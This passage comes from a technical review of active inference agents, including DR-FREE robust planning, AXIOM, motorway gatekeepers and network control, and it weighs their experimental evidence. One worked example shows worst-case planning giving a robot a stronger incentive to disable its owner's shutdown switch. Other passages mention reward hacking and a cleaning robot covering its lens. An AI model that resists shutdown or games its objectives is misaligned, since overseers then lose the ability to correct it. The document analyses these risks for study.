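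The experiment also leaves out much of what people usually mean by correction. The network's connections stayed fixed while the experimenter pushed the robot, so the network learned nothing lasting from him. The robot's controller also moved its joints in the direction of any push, which made it more compliant regardless of free energy. The experimenter followed a preset sequence, and Sawada and colleagues recommend recruiting participants for future work. *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots* (2026) applies the same principle to a robot that picks up a red cylinder and puts it back, so that it can adjust its movements when a tutor intervenes.

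### Agents that share beliefs

Friston and colleagues expect people and agents to be able to predict each other if they share a model. To illustrate the benefits of sharing, they describe a person in a dark room who feels a tail, then legs, then a trunk, and works out that there is an elephant. Six people who can talk to one another would work this out sooner, provided they all know what a trunk is.

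In the artificial version, agents would send one another probabilities. Each message would identify which part of the shared model it concerned and where it came from. In the simple case, an agent would attend to the messages it expected to learn the most from.

Such agents can easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose three robots hear the same gas alarm, which is eight times as likely to sound when there is a leak as when there isn't, and each reports it to a fourth. If the fourth robot treats the reports as independent, its belief in a leak rises from 0.1 to 0.98, although a single alarm justifies only 0.47. Recording the origin of each message would prevent this if the record included the original alarm and not just the last robot to relay the message.

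Friston and colleagues cite simulations in which agents that preferred certain partners formed echo chambers, and they list the loss of diverse perspectives as an outcome to avoid. They also argue that sharing beliefs inherently limits both conformity and eccentricity. The alarm example suggests that these limits depend on how carefully the agents track their evidence.

A network of agents might also be harder to audit than a single one. Friston and colleagues consider letting agents exchange their learned vectors directly, because vectors can carry more information than sentences. People could not read these messages without further tools. The 2024 revision of the roadmap describes the theory of shared intelligence as established, but a working demonstration and deployment at scale as still "aspirational".

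### Gatekeepers

An overseer could also leave the agent unchanged and add a gatekeeper like those Walters and colleagues tested in simulated motorway traffic. The gatekeeper holds the preferences of the people in charge and hides them from the agent, which is meant to make them harder to game.

Each run had 24 cars. Twelve formed the background traffic and changed lanes aggressively. The other twelve were eligible for supervision and could drive in either of two styles. "Hotshot" cars followed closely and changed lanes aggressively to reach their target speed, while "Defensive" cars kept a safer distance. Both styles followed fixed rules and involved no learning. Walters and colleagues compared four set-ups, each with 1,200 runs of up to 80 steps:

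| Set-up | How the twelve eligible cars drove |
|---|---|
| Hotshot baseline | All Hotshot throughout |
| Defensive baseline | All Defensive throughout |
| 4 supervised | Gatekeepers switched four cars between styles; the other eight stayed Hotshot |
| 12 supervised | Gatekeepers switched all twelve cars between styles |

Each gatekeeper simulated 128 futures, each ten steps long. It calculated a loss for each future from the car's speed, any collisions, how close the car came to others, and how fast they were approaching each other. It then averaged its risk estimate with those of neighbouring gatekeepers. The car switched to Defensive when the average rose above 2.2 and returned to Hotshot when it fell below 1.8. The gap between the thresholds prevented constant switching.

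The Hotshot baseline was faster than the Defensive one but had many more crashes and a higher average loss. Supervising four cars reduced crashes slightly but measurably from the Hotshot baseline. With all twelve supervised, crashes stayed close to the Defensive baseline for the first half of the run, while the cars drove nearly as fast as in the Hotshot baseline. Crashes then rose above the Defensive baseline. The cars' loss was lowest at around step 25, when it was well below both baselines. For most of a run, between 10 and 40 per cent of the cars drove defensively.

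The gatekeepers therefore balanced speed and safety well, at least early in the run. An operator who cared only about avoiding crashes would have done better to make every car drive defensively all the time.

The experiment provides much less evidence about free energy. The gatekeepers' preference prior comes from the losses by the same exponential conversion that turns rewards into preferences. The free energy of a possible future then consists of a multiple of the expected loss, an entropy term that rewards or penalises information, and a constant. Walters and colleagues dropped the entropy term because the gatekeepers could see the whole state of the traffic, and because they assumed that the loss and the preferences were correct. This left

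risk = Σ γᵗ × expected loss at step t

where γ is a discount that sets how much later steps count. As they acknowledge, the measure is then "identical to time-discounted expected utility". A designer who had never heard of free energy could have built the same gatekeepers.

The result supports using a supervisor that looks ahead, but only when the supervisor has accurate information and the right preferences. The experiment does not test whether hidden preferences prevent reward hacking, since the cars could not learn to exploit anything. It also does not compare the gatekeepers with a simpler rule, such as switching to Defensive whenever another car is too close.

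Averaging risk across neighbouring cars could also hide a danger. If a car's own risk is 2.6 and its two neighbours' risks are 1.4 and 1.7, the average is 1.9, so a Hotshot car would not switch to Defensive.

Walters and colleagues expect the full measure to prove useful in environments the gatekeepers can only partly observe. An experimenter could test this by hiding some of the cars behind lorries and running the gatekeepers in the same traffic with and without the entropy term.

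## Robustness when the agent's model is wrong

The motorway gatekeepers could see the whole state of the traffic, but most robots have to plan with a model learned from limited data, and that model will be wrong somewhere. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route across a yard or a longer one around it. Its model gives a crash a probability of 0.01 on either route. The penalty is 10 for a crash and 0.30 for the detour's extra time, so the expected penalty is 0.10 for the yard and 0.40 for the detour. If the yard has iced over and the true probability of a crash there is 0.2, the expected penalty for crossing is 2.0, but the robot still crosses because it plans with the model's figure of 0.01.

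Planning tends to make such errors worse. A planner picks the plan with the lowest estimated penalty, and a plan often comes out lowest because the model has underestimated its penalty. Suppose ten routes all have a true penalty of 0.30, and the model's estimates scatter around this figure with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.15 on average, so the robot will expect about half the true penalty.

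Expected free energy has the same weakness, because the agent calculates both risk and information gain from its model's forecasts. Minimising it under one model therefore guarantees nothing about a world that differs from that model, even if the agent's inference is exact. Wen relies here on curiosity, which can help if the robot's model treats the crash probability as uncertain, since the novelty term then rewards learning more about it. But if the model fixes the probability at 0.01, the novelty term gives no reward for investigating it, and a robot that investigates by driving onto the ice may crash before it has learned much.

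### The worst case within a radius

A more cautious planner would assess how badly each plan could turn out if the model were wrong by a limited amount. Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues, including Friston, add this assessment to free energy minimisation in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (2025), which presents a method called DR-FREE. A method is distributionally robust if its guarantee holds for every probability distribution in a stated set, not just for the one the agent has learned.

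In DR-FREE, the set contains every model whose KL divergence from the learned model is at most a chosen radius. In the yard, a model with crash probability p has a divergence of p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99) from the learned model, whose crash probability is 0.01. With a radius of 0.05 nats, p can rise to about 0.055, which raises the expected cost to 0.55.

| Radius in nats | Highest crash probability in the set | Expected cost of crossing the yard |
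|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 4.6 or more | 1 | 10 |

If the robot has driven the detour thousands of times, its radius there can be close to zero, and the detour's loss is still 0.40. A robot that judged routes by their worst case would therefore take the detour once the radius for the yard reached 0.05. If the model was right about the yard, the robot loses an unnecessary 0.30 per trip by taking the detour. A very large radius is not useful, because beyond 4.6 nats the set includes a model in which a crash is certain, and the learned crash probability of 0.01 no longer affects the result.

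### How DR-FREE chooses an action

DR-FREE produces a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, which is what reinforcement learning calls a policy. Shafiei and colleagues define the best policy π as the solution of

min over π of max over p of [ KL( p₀:N ‖ q₀:N ) + E Σₖ ( c⁽ˣ⁾ₖ(xₖ) + c⁽ᵘ⁾ₖ(uₖ) ) ]

subject to KL( pₖ(xₖ | xₖ₋₁, uₖ) ‖ p̄ₖ(xₖ | xₖ₋₁, uₖ) ) ≤ ηₖ(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

Here xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the action, p̄ is the learned model, p is the possible true environment, and η is the radius. The term in square brackets is a free energy, consisting of a divergence and the expected costs c of states and actions. The distribution p₀:N covers the run of states and actions up to step N, and q₀:N describes how that run should ideally go. Shafiei and colleagues call q the generative model, but in their main robot experiments it encodes only the goal, as a preference prior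 would. They also use "ambiguity" to mean doubt about the environment, not noisy observations. Without this doubt, and if the cost is minus the log-likelihood of the observations, their objective reduces to expected free energy.

The agent solves the problem in these steps.

1. It starts from its learned model, which predicts the next state for each action.
2. It looks up the radius for each action in the present state. The designer supplies this function, and it should be large where the model is doubtful.
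3. For each action, it calculates the highest free energy that any model within the radius could produce. This equals η + c̃. The η appears because the worst model always lies at the edge of the set, and the agent finds c̃ by searching over a single number, α.
4. It gives each action a probability that falls as this worst-case figure rises:

π*ₖ(uₖ | xₖ₋₁) = qₖ(uₖ | xₖ₋₁) × exp( −c⁽ᵘ⁾ₖ(uₖ) − ηₖ(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) − c̃(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) ) / Z

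The agent can plan several steps ahead by working backwards from the last step, as in sophisticated inference. The experiments used the version that looks only one step ahead.

With the search in the third step, the agent does not have to examine alternative models one by one. Suppose for simplicity that q equals the learned model. For the yard, c̃ is then the minimum over α of α ln(0.99 + 0.01 exp(10/α)) + 0.05α. This minimum is 0.55, the worst-case cost in the table, and occurs at an α of about 5.7. Adding the radius gives 0.60 for the yard, compared with 0.40 for the detour.

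With these figures, the worst-case step lowers the probability that the robot crosses the yard from 0.57 to 0.45. The robot would still cross on almost half of its trips, because the policy draws actions at random. If the designer multiplied all the costs by ten, the worst-case step would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.17. The robot's caution therefore depends on the scale of the costs as well as on the radius.

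### Rovers with a biased model

Shafiei and colleagues tested DR-FREE on the Robotarium, a testbed with small wheeled robots and a detailed simulator. An 11 cm wide rover had to reach a goal in a 3 by 2 metre area without hitting obstacles. It learned its model from random movements, and the researchers deliberately corrupted the recorded positions by adding a tenth to each coordinate. A rover one metre from the centre was therefore recorded as being about 10 cm further out.

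The experiments compared DR-FREE with an agent that minimises the same free energy under the learned model alone, which is equivalent to DR-FREE with a radius of zero. In the simulator, DR-FREE reached the goal from every starting point. The agent without the worst-case step drove into obstacles unless the direct path was clear, and planning up to 50 steps ahead did not help. On the physical robots, DR-FREE reached the goal in 763 steps, while the other agent hit an obstacle.

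Shafiei and colleagues attribute these crashes to an imbalance in the simpler agent's objective. The divergence from the goal was so much larger than the penalty for obstacles that the agent in effect ignored the obstacles and headed straight for the goal. The wrong model mattered too, because an agent with a radius of zero completed the task when it had the true dynamics. They acknowledge that an agent without the worst-case step might succeed if its model or planning suited the task better.

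The choice of radius makes the result harder to interpret. For each action, the radius was the divergence between the goal distribution and the learned model's prediction, capped at 100 nats. It therefore depended on how close the model predicted the rover would be to its goal, not on how wrong the model was. The cap is also very high. If the learned model had the same spread as the true dynamics, a radius of 100 nats would let the worst case displace the rover by more than 40 cm in a single step, while its motors move it less than 1 cm per step.

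Because the policy multiplies each probability by exp(−η), a radius of this kind also pulls the rover towards the goal wherever the radius is below the cap. When the researchers increased the radius by half and removed the cap, this pull dominated and the rover drove into an obstacle. They describe this as trading the risk of a wrong model for physical risk. With a radius 90 per cent smaller than the original, the rover still completed the task, although the true dynamics were not always inside the set.

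The researchers also gave the biased model to *maximum diffusion*, or MaxDiff, a reinforcement learning method that rewards varied paths through the environment as well as success. When MaxDiff planned two steps ahead, it succeeded from at most half of the twelve starting points. When it planned 20 steps ahead, with 50 sampled paths, it succeeded from all of them. With those settings on the physical robots, it took 637 steps. Each action required 0.02 seconds of computation, compared with 0.22 seconds for DR-FREE. A reward-based planner that doesn't explicitly account for the worst case could cope with the same bias by planning further ahead, although it did worse again when it planned too far ahead.

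In a harder test, DR-FREE controlled the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, using a neural network that had learned the dynamics from 10,000 random movements. The goal was to move forward for 1,000 steps without the body rising or sinking too far. DR-FREE had the highest average reward over 30 runs and never failed in this way. The same agent with a radius of zero failed in 6 per cent of its runs, MaxDiff in 20 per cent and a standard sampling-based planner in 23 per cent.

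These failure rates are weaker evidence than they look. Six per cent of 30 runs is about two, so chance could easily explain the difference between DR-FREE and the agent without the worst-case step. MaxDiff and the sampling-based planner planned only two steps ahead, the setting where MaxDiff had done worst with the rovers.

### Learning the model and the costs

DR-FREE needs a learned model and a cost function before it starts. *Learning-Based Robust Control* (Jesawada, Russo and colleagues, 2026) combines it with MaxDiff so that the agent learns the model and the cost function while it acts. The combined method sets q to a more spread-out version of the learned model, which encourages exploration, and keeps the worst-case calculation.

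They first tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. After training, the method reached the goal in 18 of 20 trials, while MaxDiff reached it in 6. Both looked only one step ahead, which isolates the effect of the worst-case step, but MaxDiff therefore lacked the longer horizon that had helped it with the rovers.

They then trained a simulated Franka robot arm to carry a block around an obstacle, and transferred the result to a real Franka Research 3 arm without further tuning. The real arm picked up a cube and moved it straight across an empty table. When there was an obstacle in the way, the arm lifted the cube over it. This is encouraging evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, but the paper describes only two runs on the real arm, with no success rate and no comparison with another method.

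Jesawada and colleagues also varied the radius in a pick-and-place task with obstacles. They ran five trials at each setting and counted a trial as a success if the arm reached the goal and stayed at least 7 cm from the centre of every obstacle.

| Radius, as a multiple of the default | Average cost, relative to the default | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 100% |
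| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 80% |
| 100 | 9.50 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 56.8 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 148 | 0% |

Without the worst-case step, the arm still succeeded in every trial, but at nearly twice the cost. The step therefore made its movements more efficient but was not necessary for avoiding obstacles. The default radius again came from the divergence between the goal and the model's prediction. As the radius grew, the arm increasingly headed for the goal regardless of obstacles, as the rover had. A designer who assumes that more robust means safer could therefore make a robot more dangerous by increasing the radius.

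### What produces the robustness

The worst-case step explains DR-FREE's successes better than free energy minimisation does. With a radius of zero, the rover still minimised free energy, but it crashed. The yard calculation also needs only a probability, a cost and a radius, so a reward maximiser could do it just as well.

Reinforcement learning has long had methods of this kind. Jesawada and colleagues describe how some researchers train agents against an adversary that disturbs them, while others vary the masses and friction in a simulator so that the agent learns to cope with different conditions. *Robust Markov decision processes* are closest to DR-FREE. In these, the agent chooses the policy with the highest reward under the worst model in a set, and some versions, like DR-FREE, define the set by KL divergence.

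Shafiei and colleagues argue that these methods cannot solve their problem, because the divergence in the free energy makes the search for the worst environment nonlinear. Solving it is a mathematical advance that is useful to designers who already want to minimise free energy, but it gives designers who use rewards no reason to switch. Neither paper tests whether free energy adds anything by comparing its method with a robust reinforcement learner that has the same learned model and radius.

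Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, makes agents robust to some disturbances without additional mechanisms. Like control as inference, it maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this maximises a lower bound on the reward the agent would collect under certain disturbances to the dynamics and the reward function.

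Random actions can protect an agent from changes in its rewards. Suppose a robot chooses between two equally good routes. An opponent sees how often the robot takes each route, then adds a bonus of b₁ to one and b₂ to the other. The opponent wants the robot to gain as little as possible but must satisfy exp(−b₁) + exp(−b₂) = 1. If the robot always takes the same route, the opponent can reduce the bonus there to zero. If the robot chooses at random with equal probability, its average bonus is at least 0.69, the entropy of a fair coin. In general, the lowest average bonus the opponent can force equals the entropy of the robot's choice, so maximising reward plus entropy is the same as maximising reward against this opponent.

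*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible reward functions, there is a single reward function with which maximum-entropy reinforcement learning finds a policy that is optimal in the worst case over that set. But the proof constructs this function from that policy, so a designer would first have to solve the worst-case problem.

DR-FREE has an advantage over the maximum-entropy approach because its designer can specify in advance which changes the agent must withstand. As Shafiei and colleagues point out, in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning the size of this set of changes depends on how random the optimal policy turns out to be, and explicit bounds exist only for discrete problems. A maximum-entropy agent also has to train on a more pessimistic reward than the one it must robustly maximise. Eysenbach and Levine claim only that maximum-entropy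 reinforcement learning is a simple robust method with formal guarantees, not that it is the best one. Robust Markov decision processes share DR-FREE's advantage, since their designers also choose the set of changes.

### Errors the radius does not cover

The guarantee applies only if the true environment lies inside the set. The icy yard, with a crash probability of 0.2, is 0.43 nats from the learned model. With a radius of 0.05, a designer would have calculated a worst-case cost of 0.55, but the true cost would have been 2.0. She has to choose the radius before she knows about the ice, and Shafiei and colleagues leave estimating the radius from data to future work.

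No radius covers an event to which the learned model gives zero probability, because any positive probability would make the divergence from the model infinite. If the robot's model instead gave a crash a probability of one in a million, a radius of 0.05 would raise it to 0.0064. The choice of q can create a similar gap. DR-FREE excludes any environment that could reach a state to which q gives zero probability, because such an environment would make the free energy infinite. A designer who expressed an absolute prohibition as a zero in q would remove the forbidden state from the dangers the planner accounts for.

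The original version of DR-FREE also assumes the costs are correct. The rovers got the obstacles' positions from the cost function, so an unlisted obstacle would be an error in the costs, and a larger radius around the dynamics would not reveal it. The same applies to preferences that reward the wrong thing, such as a tidy image instead of a tidy room.

Jesawada and colleagues extend the guarantee to limited errors in the costs. They add a running total of the cost to the state, with random noise of standard deviation σ, so that an error in the cost can be treated as an error in the dynamics. If the error is never larger than Δ, the radius has to grow by Δ²/2σ², which increases with the square of the error. For the cleaning robot that covered its lens, the preferences over the camera image understated the true cost by about 4.6 nats. With σ equal to 1, the radius would have to grow by about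 10.6 nats to cover this error. The designer would also have to know in advance that an error this large was possible, and if she knew that, she could correct the preferences instead.

In *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026) assume that the agent knows its environment, and take the worst case over q instead. When q encodes the goal, their method protects the agent against a somewhat inaccurate description of what its designer wants. The costs stay fixed, and the radius again limits how wrong the description can be.

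This version is harder to solve because the search for the worst q is not convex, so a search that improves step by step can get stuck at a point that is not the true worst case. The paper adapts an existing algorithm and shows that it converges, but its proof sketch establishes only that no small change to q would make the result worse. A more distant q still could, and the agent might then underestimate how badly things could go.

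The test used a simulated pendulum that the agent had to keep upright by applying torque. The model q described a pendulum standing still at the top, and the radius grew with the pendulum's speed and the torque. On average over 100 simulations, the agent stabilised the pendulum. No comparison was reported with an agent that ignored the doubt about q, so the experiment shows that the method can control a simulated pendulum but not that the worst-case step was necessary. The method was not tested on hardware.

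Worst-case planning can amplify a bad preference. Suppose the event with a loss of 10 is the owner switching the robot off, and the model gives it a probability of 0.01. With a radius of 0.05, the robot plans as if the probability were 0.055. Disabling the switch then reduces its expected loss by 0.55 instead of 0.10, so planning for errors in its model gives the robot a stronger reason to resist shutdown.

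## What the agents built so far have shown

Most of the examples so far involve a few probabilities that a designer could write on one page. An agent that works from camera images or runs a telephone network needs a much larger model, and it usually has to learn at least part of that model itself. Researchers have been building such agents since about 2018. Their experiments mostly measure how well the agents do their tasks, but the details of the designs also matter for safety. A safety argument based on expected free energy applies only to agents that calculate it, and many working agents calculate something simpler.

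### Neural networks in place of tables

The early designs replaced the tables used in small agents with neural networks. Typically, one network turns an image into a belief about the hidden state, a second predicts the next state, and a third reconstructs the image from the state. A fourth, called the critic, estimates the expected free energy of each action. Champion, Grześ and colleagues reviewed eight such designs in *Deconstructing deep active inference* and concluded that none was a complete and definitive version of the theory.

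Ueltzhöffer's 2018 agent drove the mountain car. It minimised variational free energy added up over time and did not use expected free energy. Ueltzhöffer wrote the target position into one of the numbers in the hidden state. Champion and colleagues point out that this would be hard in a game like Pac-Man, where the agent sees only an image and has to eat dots while avoiding ghosts. Millidge's 2020 agent balanced a pole on a cart. The mathematics in his paper assumes a hidden state, but the program has none, so it is unclear how the program calculates what the agent would learn.

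Fountas and co-workers built the most ambitious of these agents, also in 2020. It combined four networks with Monte Carlo tree search and learned to move shapes to the correct corner of an image. Its formula for expected free energy depends on two independence assumptions that the team did not prove. Champion and colleagues struggled to reproduce its results in a second environment, Animal-AI.

Other groups used free energy to control the robots Nao, TIAGo and iCub. They used a single network to predict what the robot would sense, and none to predict the next state. In 2022 Schneider and co-workers built a robot that planned how to handle objects by maximising expected reward plus information gain. They could derive expected free energy from this objective, but only by assuming, among other things, that the robot observed the state without error.

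### An agent that avoided learning

Champion and colleagues then built an agent one network at a time to find out which parts helped. They used the same task as Fountas and co-workers. Each image contains a square, an ellipse or a heart, which the agent can move up, down, left or right. The agent should take squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. When a shape crosses the bottom edge, the reward depends on how close it is to the correct corner, and is zero in the middle. If the shape has not crossed after 50 actions, the agent receives a reward of −1.

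The researchers compared two versions of the finished agent that were identical except that one minimised expected free energy and the other only maximised reward. They trained each version for 500,000 steps with three rules for choosing actions: always take the best one, draw one at random according to the scores, or usually take the best one but sometimes explore at random. They also trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO.

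The version that maximised reward did better than all three standard algorithms when it occasionally explored at random. It did about as well as PPO, but less consistently, when it always took the best action, and it failed when it drew its actions at random. The version that minimised expected free energy failed with all three ways of choosing actions, because it soon chose "down" almost every time. In another test, the agent maximised reward alone for the first 200,000 steps. The researchers then added the information term at only 1 per cent of its normal strength, which still greatly reduced the reward the agent collected.

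The trouble came from an approximation. In place of the exact information gain, the agent's score contained

KL( state predicted before the observation ‖ state inferred after it )

The agent lowers its score by making this divergence small, so it does best when its observations only confirm its predictions. An agent that always moves down becomes very good at predicting what will happen next. Moving down is also the best choice for an agent that repeats one action. The shape is as likely to cross the edge on the right side as on the wrong one, so the average reward is zero, whereas repeating any other action ends in −1.

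The gas detector shows how far the approximation can be from the exact formula. If a robot gives a leak a probability of 0.5 and can take a reading that is right 95 per cent of the time, the exact formula subtracts an information gain of 0.49 nats from the score for taking the reading. The approximation adds 0.83 nats instead. The exact formula pairs each possible state with the readings it would produce. The approximation averages over the states the robot expected beforehand, including the one the reading has just made improbable, so it counts a large change in belief as an error.

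Champion and colleagues found a related fault in the formula from which many of these designs start. The formula gives sensible answers if the agent's forecast and its prior over states agree. Suppose, however, that the forecast under a plan gives a leak a probability of 0.5, the prior gives it 0.1, and the sensor is useless. The formula then gives an information gain of −0.51 nats, although the robot has learned nothing. An agent that maximised this quantity would favour plans whose outcomes matched its prior. The exact derivation avoids this by requiring the forecast to obey Bayes' rule, but forecasts from separately trained networks may not do so.

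The agent could do the task when the reward was large enough to drown out the information term. The researchers gave both versions a larger critic and multiplied the rewards by different amounts:

| Rewards multiplied by | Score when maximising reward | Score when minimising expected free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

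The agent behaved much like one that stays in a dark room, even though its designers had included a term meant to make it explore. This undermines the assumption that choosing expected free energy as the objective will make an agent curious. It does not refute expected free energy itself, since the planners that Nuijten and colleagues tested in small mazes sought out information and used it. Advocates who expect a household robot to ask questions when it is unsure need to check that its program rewards it for learning the answers. Champion and colleagues leave open which formula would work with neural networks.

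### AXIOM

Researchers at VERSES, the company behind the white paper, took a different approach with university colleagues. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe an agent that learns simple video games from the screen without any neural networks. Its model has four parts:

1. **Finding objects.** The first part assigns each pixel to an object, which it describes by its position, colour and size.
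2. **Recognising types.** The second groups objects by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to other balls.
3. **Describing motion.** The third keeps a list of simple motions, such as falling or sliding. Each is a linear rule that gives an object's next position from its present one.
4. **Predicting interactions.** The fourth predicts which motion comes next and what reward will follow. It takes into account where the object is, what it is close to and what the agent does.

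AXIOM starts with very little in each part and adds to it during play. If nothing in the model explains a new observation well enough, AXIOM creates a new entry, such as a new type of object. Every 500 frames, it looks for entries in the fourth part that it can merge without making its predictions worse. Merging lets it generalise from single events. For example, after the ball has hit the bottom of the screen in a few places and AXIOM has lost points each time, it can learn that it loses points wherever the ball hits the bottom. In a game called Hunt, it scored 206 points with merging and 48 without.

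AXIOM updates its beliefs once per frame by minimising variational free energy. The beliefs are factorised across objects, time steps and parameters, the kind of shortcut that made the robot in the gas example overconfident. To plan, it imagines up to 512 sequences of 32 actions, simulates each one three times and calculates

value of a plan = Σ γᵗ × ( predicted reward + 0.1 × information gain )

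where γ is a discount of 0.99 per step. It then takes the first action of the best plan. The paper's general formula has the opposite sign for the information gain, apparently by mistake, because the planning algorithm and the discussion of the results both treat it as a bonus.

The predicted reward here is a forecast of the points the game will award. AXIOM has no separate prior over preferred outcomes, so the score it uses to choose plans lacks the kind of risk term that made the free energy minimiser less inclined to cover its lens. In practice, AXIOM plans as a reward maximiser with an exploration bonus. Its results are evidence about the benefits of an object-based model and Bayesian learning, but they cannot show that preferences are safer than rewards.

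### The ten games

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games they had designed with the help of a language model. The games have plain, single-coloured objects, and people can learn them within minutes. They compared AXIOM with two reinforcement learning agents known for learning quickly: BBF, which has no world model, and DreamerV3, which learns one with neural networks. Each agent played for 10,000 steps, and the table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

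| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

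AXIOM had the highest average of the three agents in six games and tied for it in two. In Gold and Hunt, it learned to score well while the other two had barely started to learn. The paper says that AXIOM did at least as well as both in every game, but its average was lower than theirs in Cross and Drive. Its results in Cross varied so much between runs that the gap with BBF could easily be due to chance.

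The games suit AXIOM unusually well because the researchers designed them to match its model's assumptions that objects are separate, move in simple ways and seldom interact. They acknowledge that they built these assumptions in by hand. BBF and DreamerV3 improve with more practice in the games where they had seemed to play at random, so the comparison measures how fast the agents learn, not how well they eventually play. The result would be stronger if an independent team reproduced it with games it chose itself.

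The last column, which matters more for the safety claims, shows that AXIOM had a higher average without the information gain in eight of the ten games. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the one in Drive is clear. The information gain bonus did help in Bounce, where the agent began to score sooner, but Heins and colleagues explain that it can also draw the agent towards informative situations where it loses points. This tendency could be dangerous if losing points stood for hitting a pedestrian, and a designer would need to consider it before describing curiosity as a form of caution.

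AXIOM's model has between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating it takes 18 milliseconds per step, against 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. AXIOM's planning takes longer, between 252 and 534 milliseconds per step. On the same type of graphics processor, AXIOM and BBF both finished 10,000 steps in about half an hour, while DreamerV3 needed two and a half hours.

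### Reading AXIOM and changing its world

A person can read parts of AXIOM's model directly. Heins and colleagues plot where on the screen the agent expects to gain or lose points, and show that in the game Impact it expects a loss where the player would miss the ball. They can also draw the paths it predicts for each object. This is better evidence for readability than a design on paper, because AXIOM learned the model from pixels and people could still understand it. But the games have only a few kinds of object, and the researchers did not test whether people could predict the agent's next action from these plots.

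The researchers also tested how AXIOM copes with a change halfway through a game by altering either the shape or the colour of every object after 5,000 steps of Explode. Changing the shapes had little effect because AXIOM still recognised each object's type. When the colours changed, it treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they moved, so its score dipped slightly and then recovered. The researchers could prevent the dip by telling AXIOM in advance to rely on shape alone, which was easy to do because its model is readable.

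This is some support for Wen's claim that active inference agents cope well with changed conditions. But only the appearance of the objects changed, not the rules or rewards. An agent faces a harder problem if a harmless object becomes dangerous without looking any different, because it will at first trust a prediction that is now wrong.

The AXIOM paper claims much less than the VERSES white paper, which gave a one-year timetable for artificial general intelligence. Sixteen months later, Heins and colleagues called AXIOM a meaningful step towards agents with compact, readable models. They said they had not yet tried it on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning research, and named Atari games and Minecraft as future goals.

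### Running a mobile network

Some researchers have moved from games to practical control problems. In *BRAIN*, Basaran, Maier and Dressler (2026) apply active inference to a mobile phone network that shares its radio capacity among three services. One provides fast data, one carries messages that must arrive with little delay, and one connects large numbers of simple devices. At regular intervals, the agent decides how much capacity each service gets and how to schedule its traffic. They ran the agent on a physical testbed.

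Basaran and colleagues were concerned about forgetting. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a reinforcement learning agent on the three services in turn. It got worse at the earlier services as it learned the later ones, and needed resource-intensive retraining when the original conditions returned. BRAIN instead keeps updating its beliefs about the state of the network as new measurements arrive. The team reports that BRAIN was up to 28.3 per cent more robust to sudden shifts in traffic than the agents they compared it with, and needed no retraining.

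This is closer to a real use than a video game, and a network that keeps urgent messages moving during a surge is safer for the people who depend on it. But the figure is a best case, as "up to" indicates. Basaran and colleagues attribute it to continual updating, which a reward maximiser with a model of the network could also do.

BRAIN also shows its operators what it believes about each service, and how much each decision depends on its goals and how much on reducing uncertainty. Basaran and colleagues write that the built-in explainability of active inference had "yet to be concretely validated" in earlier work. An experimenter could test it by introducing a fault into the network and seeing whether operators find the fault sooner with these explanations than without them.

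The designer of BRAIN still has to define good service. The reinforcement learning version of the problem defines it with a weighted sum of data speed, waiting messages and successful deliveries. BRAIN defines it with expectations about the same kinds of measurement, for example that few urgent messages should be waiting.

### Catching a ball

The tasks in this field still tend to be small. *JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, October 2026) offers a game like Pong as a benchmark for active inference, because earlier agents had played such games on grids of 5 by 6 or 8 by 4 squares. In the new game, a ball falls for a few seconds and the agent slides a bat sideways to meet it. Positions and speeds vary continuously, and 15 numbers describe the whole state.

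Kaul and colleagues compared an active inference agent with a simple program that calculates where the ball will land and moves the bat there. Both received noisy measurements of the ball's position. The simple program caught fewer balls as the noise increased and the ball's path became harder to predict, while the active inference agent was more reliable if it could consider enough plans and look far enough ahead. The comparison did not include a reinforcement learning agent.

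In most of the experiments, the researchers left out the information term because the agent already knew how the ball and bat moved. Its score was then minus the expected log-preference. This is an evidence objective, and maximising reward would give the same choices. The preference also worked like a reward, because more contact was always better. It was a bell curve centred on a contact signal of 1, but even a perfect catch produced a signal of only about 0.5, so the agent could never overshoot its target.

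A second agent had to play from an image of the game. A small neural network, trained on clean and slightly noisy images, estimated the positions from the image. The researchers then tested the agent with much stronger noise. The table gives the share of balls the agent caught in 30 attempts, using images of 32 by 32 pixels.

| Image | Falls straight, known speed | Falls straight, unknown speed | Falls at an angle, unknown speed |
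|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 90% | 67% |
| Strong random noise in every pixel | 60% | 72% | 43% |
| 5% of pixels turned black or white | 39% | 27% | 12% |

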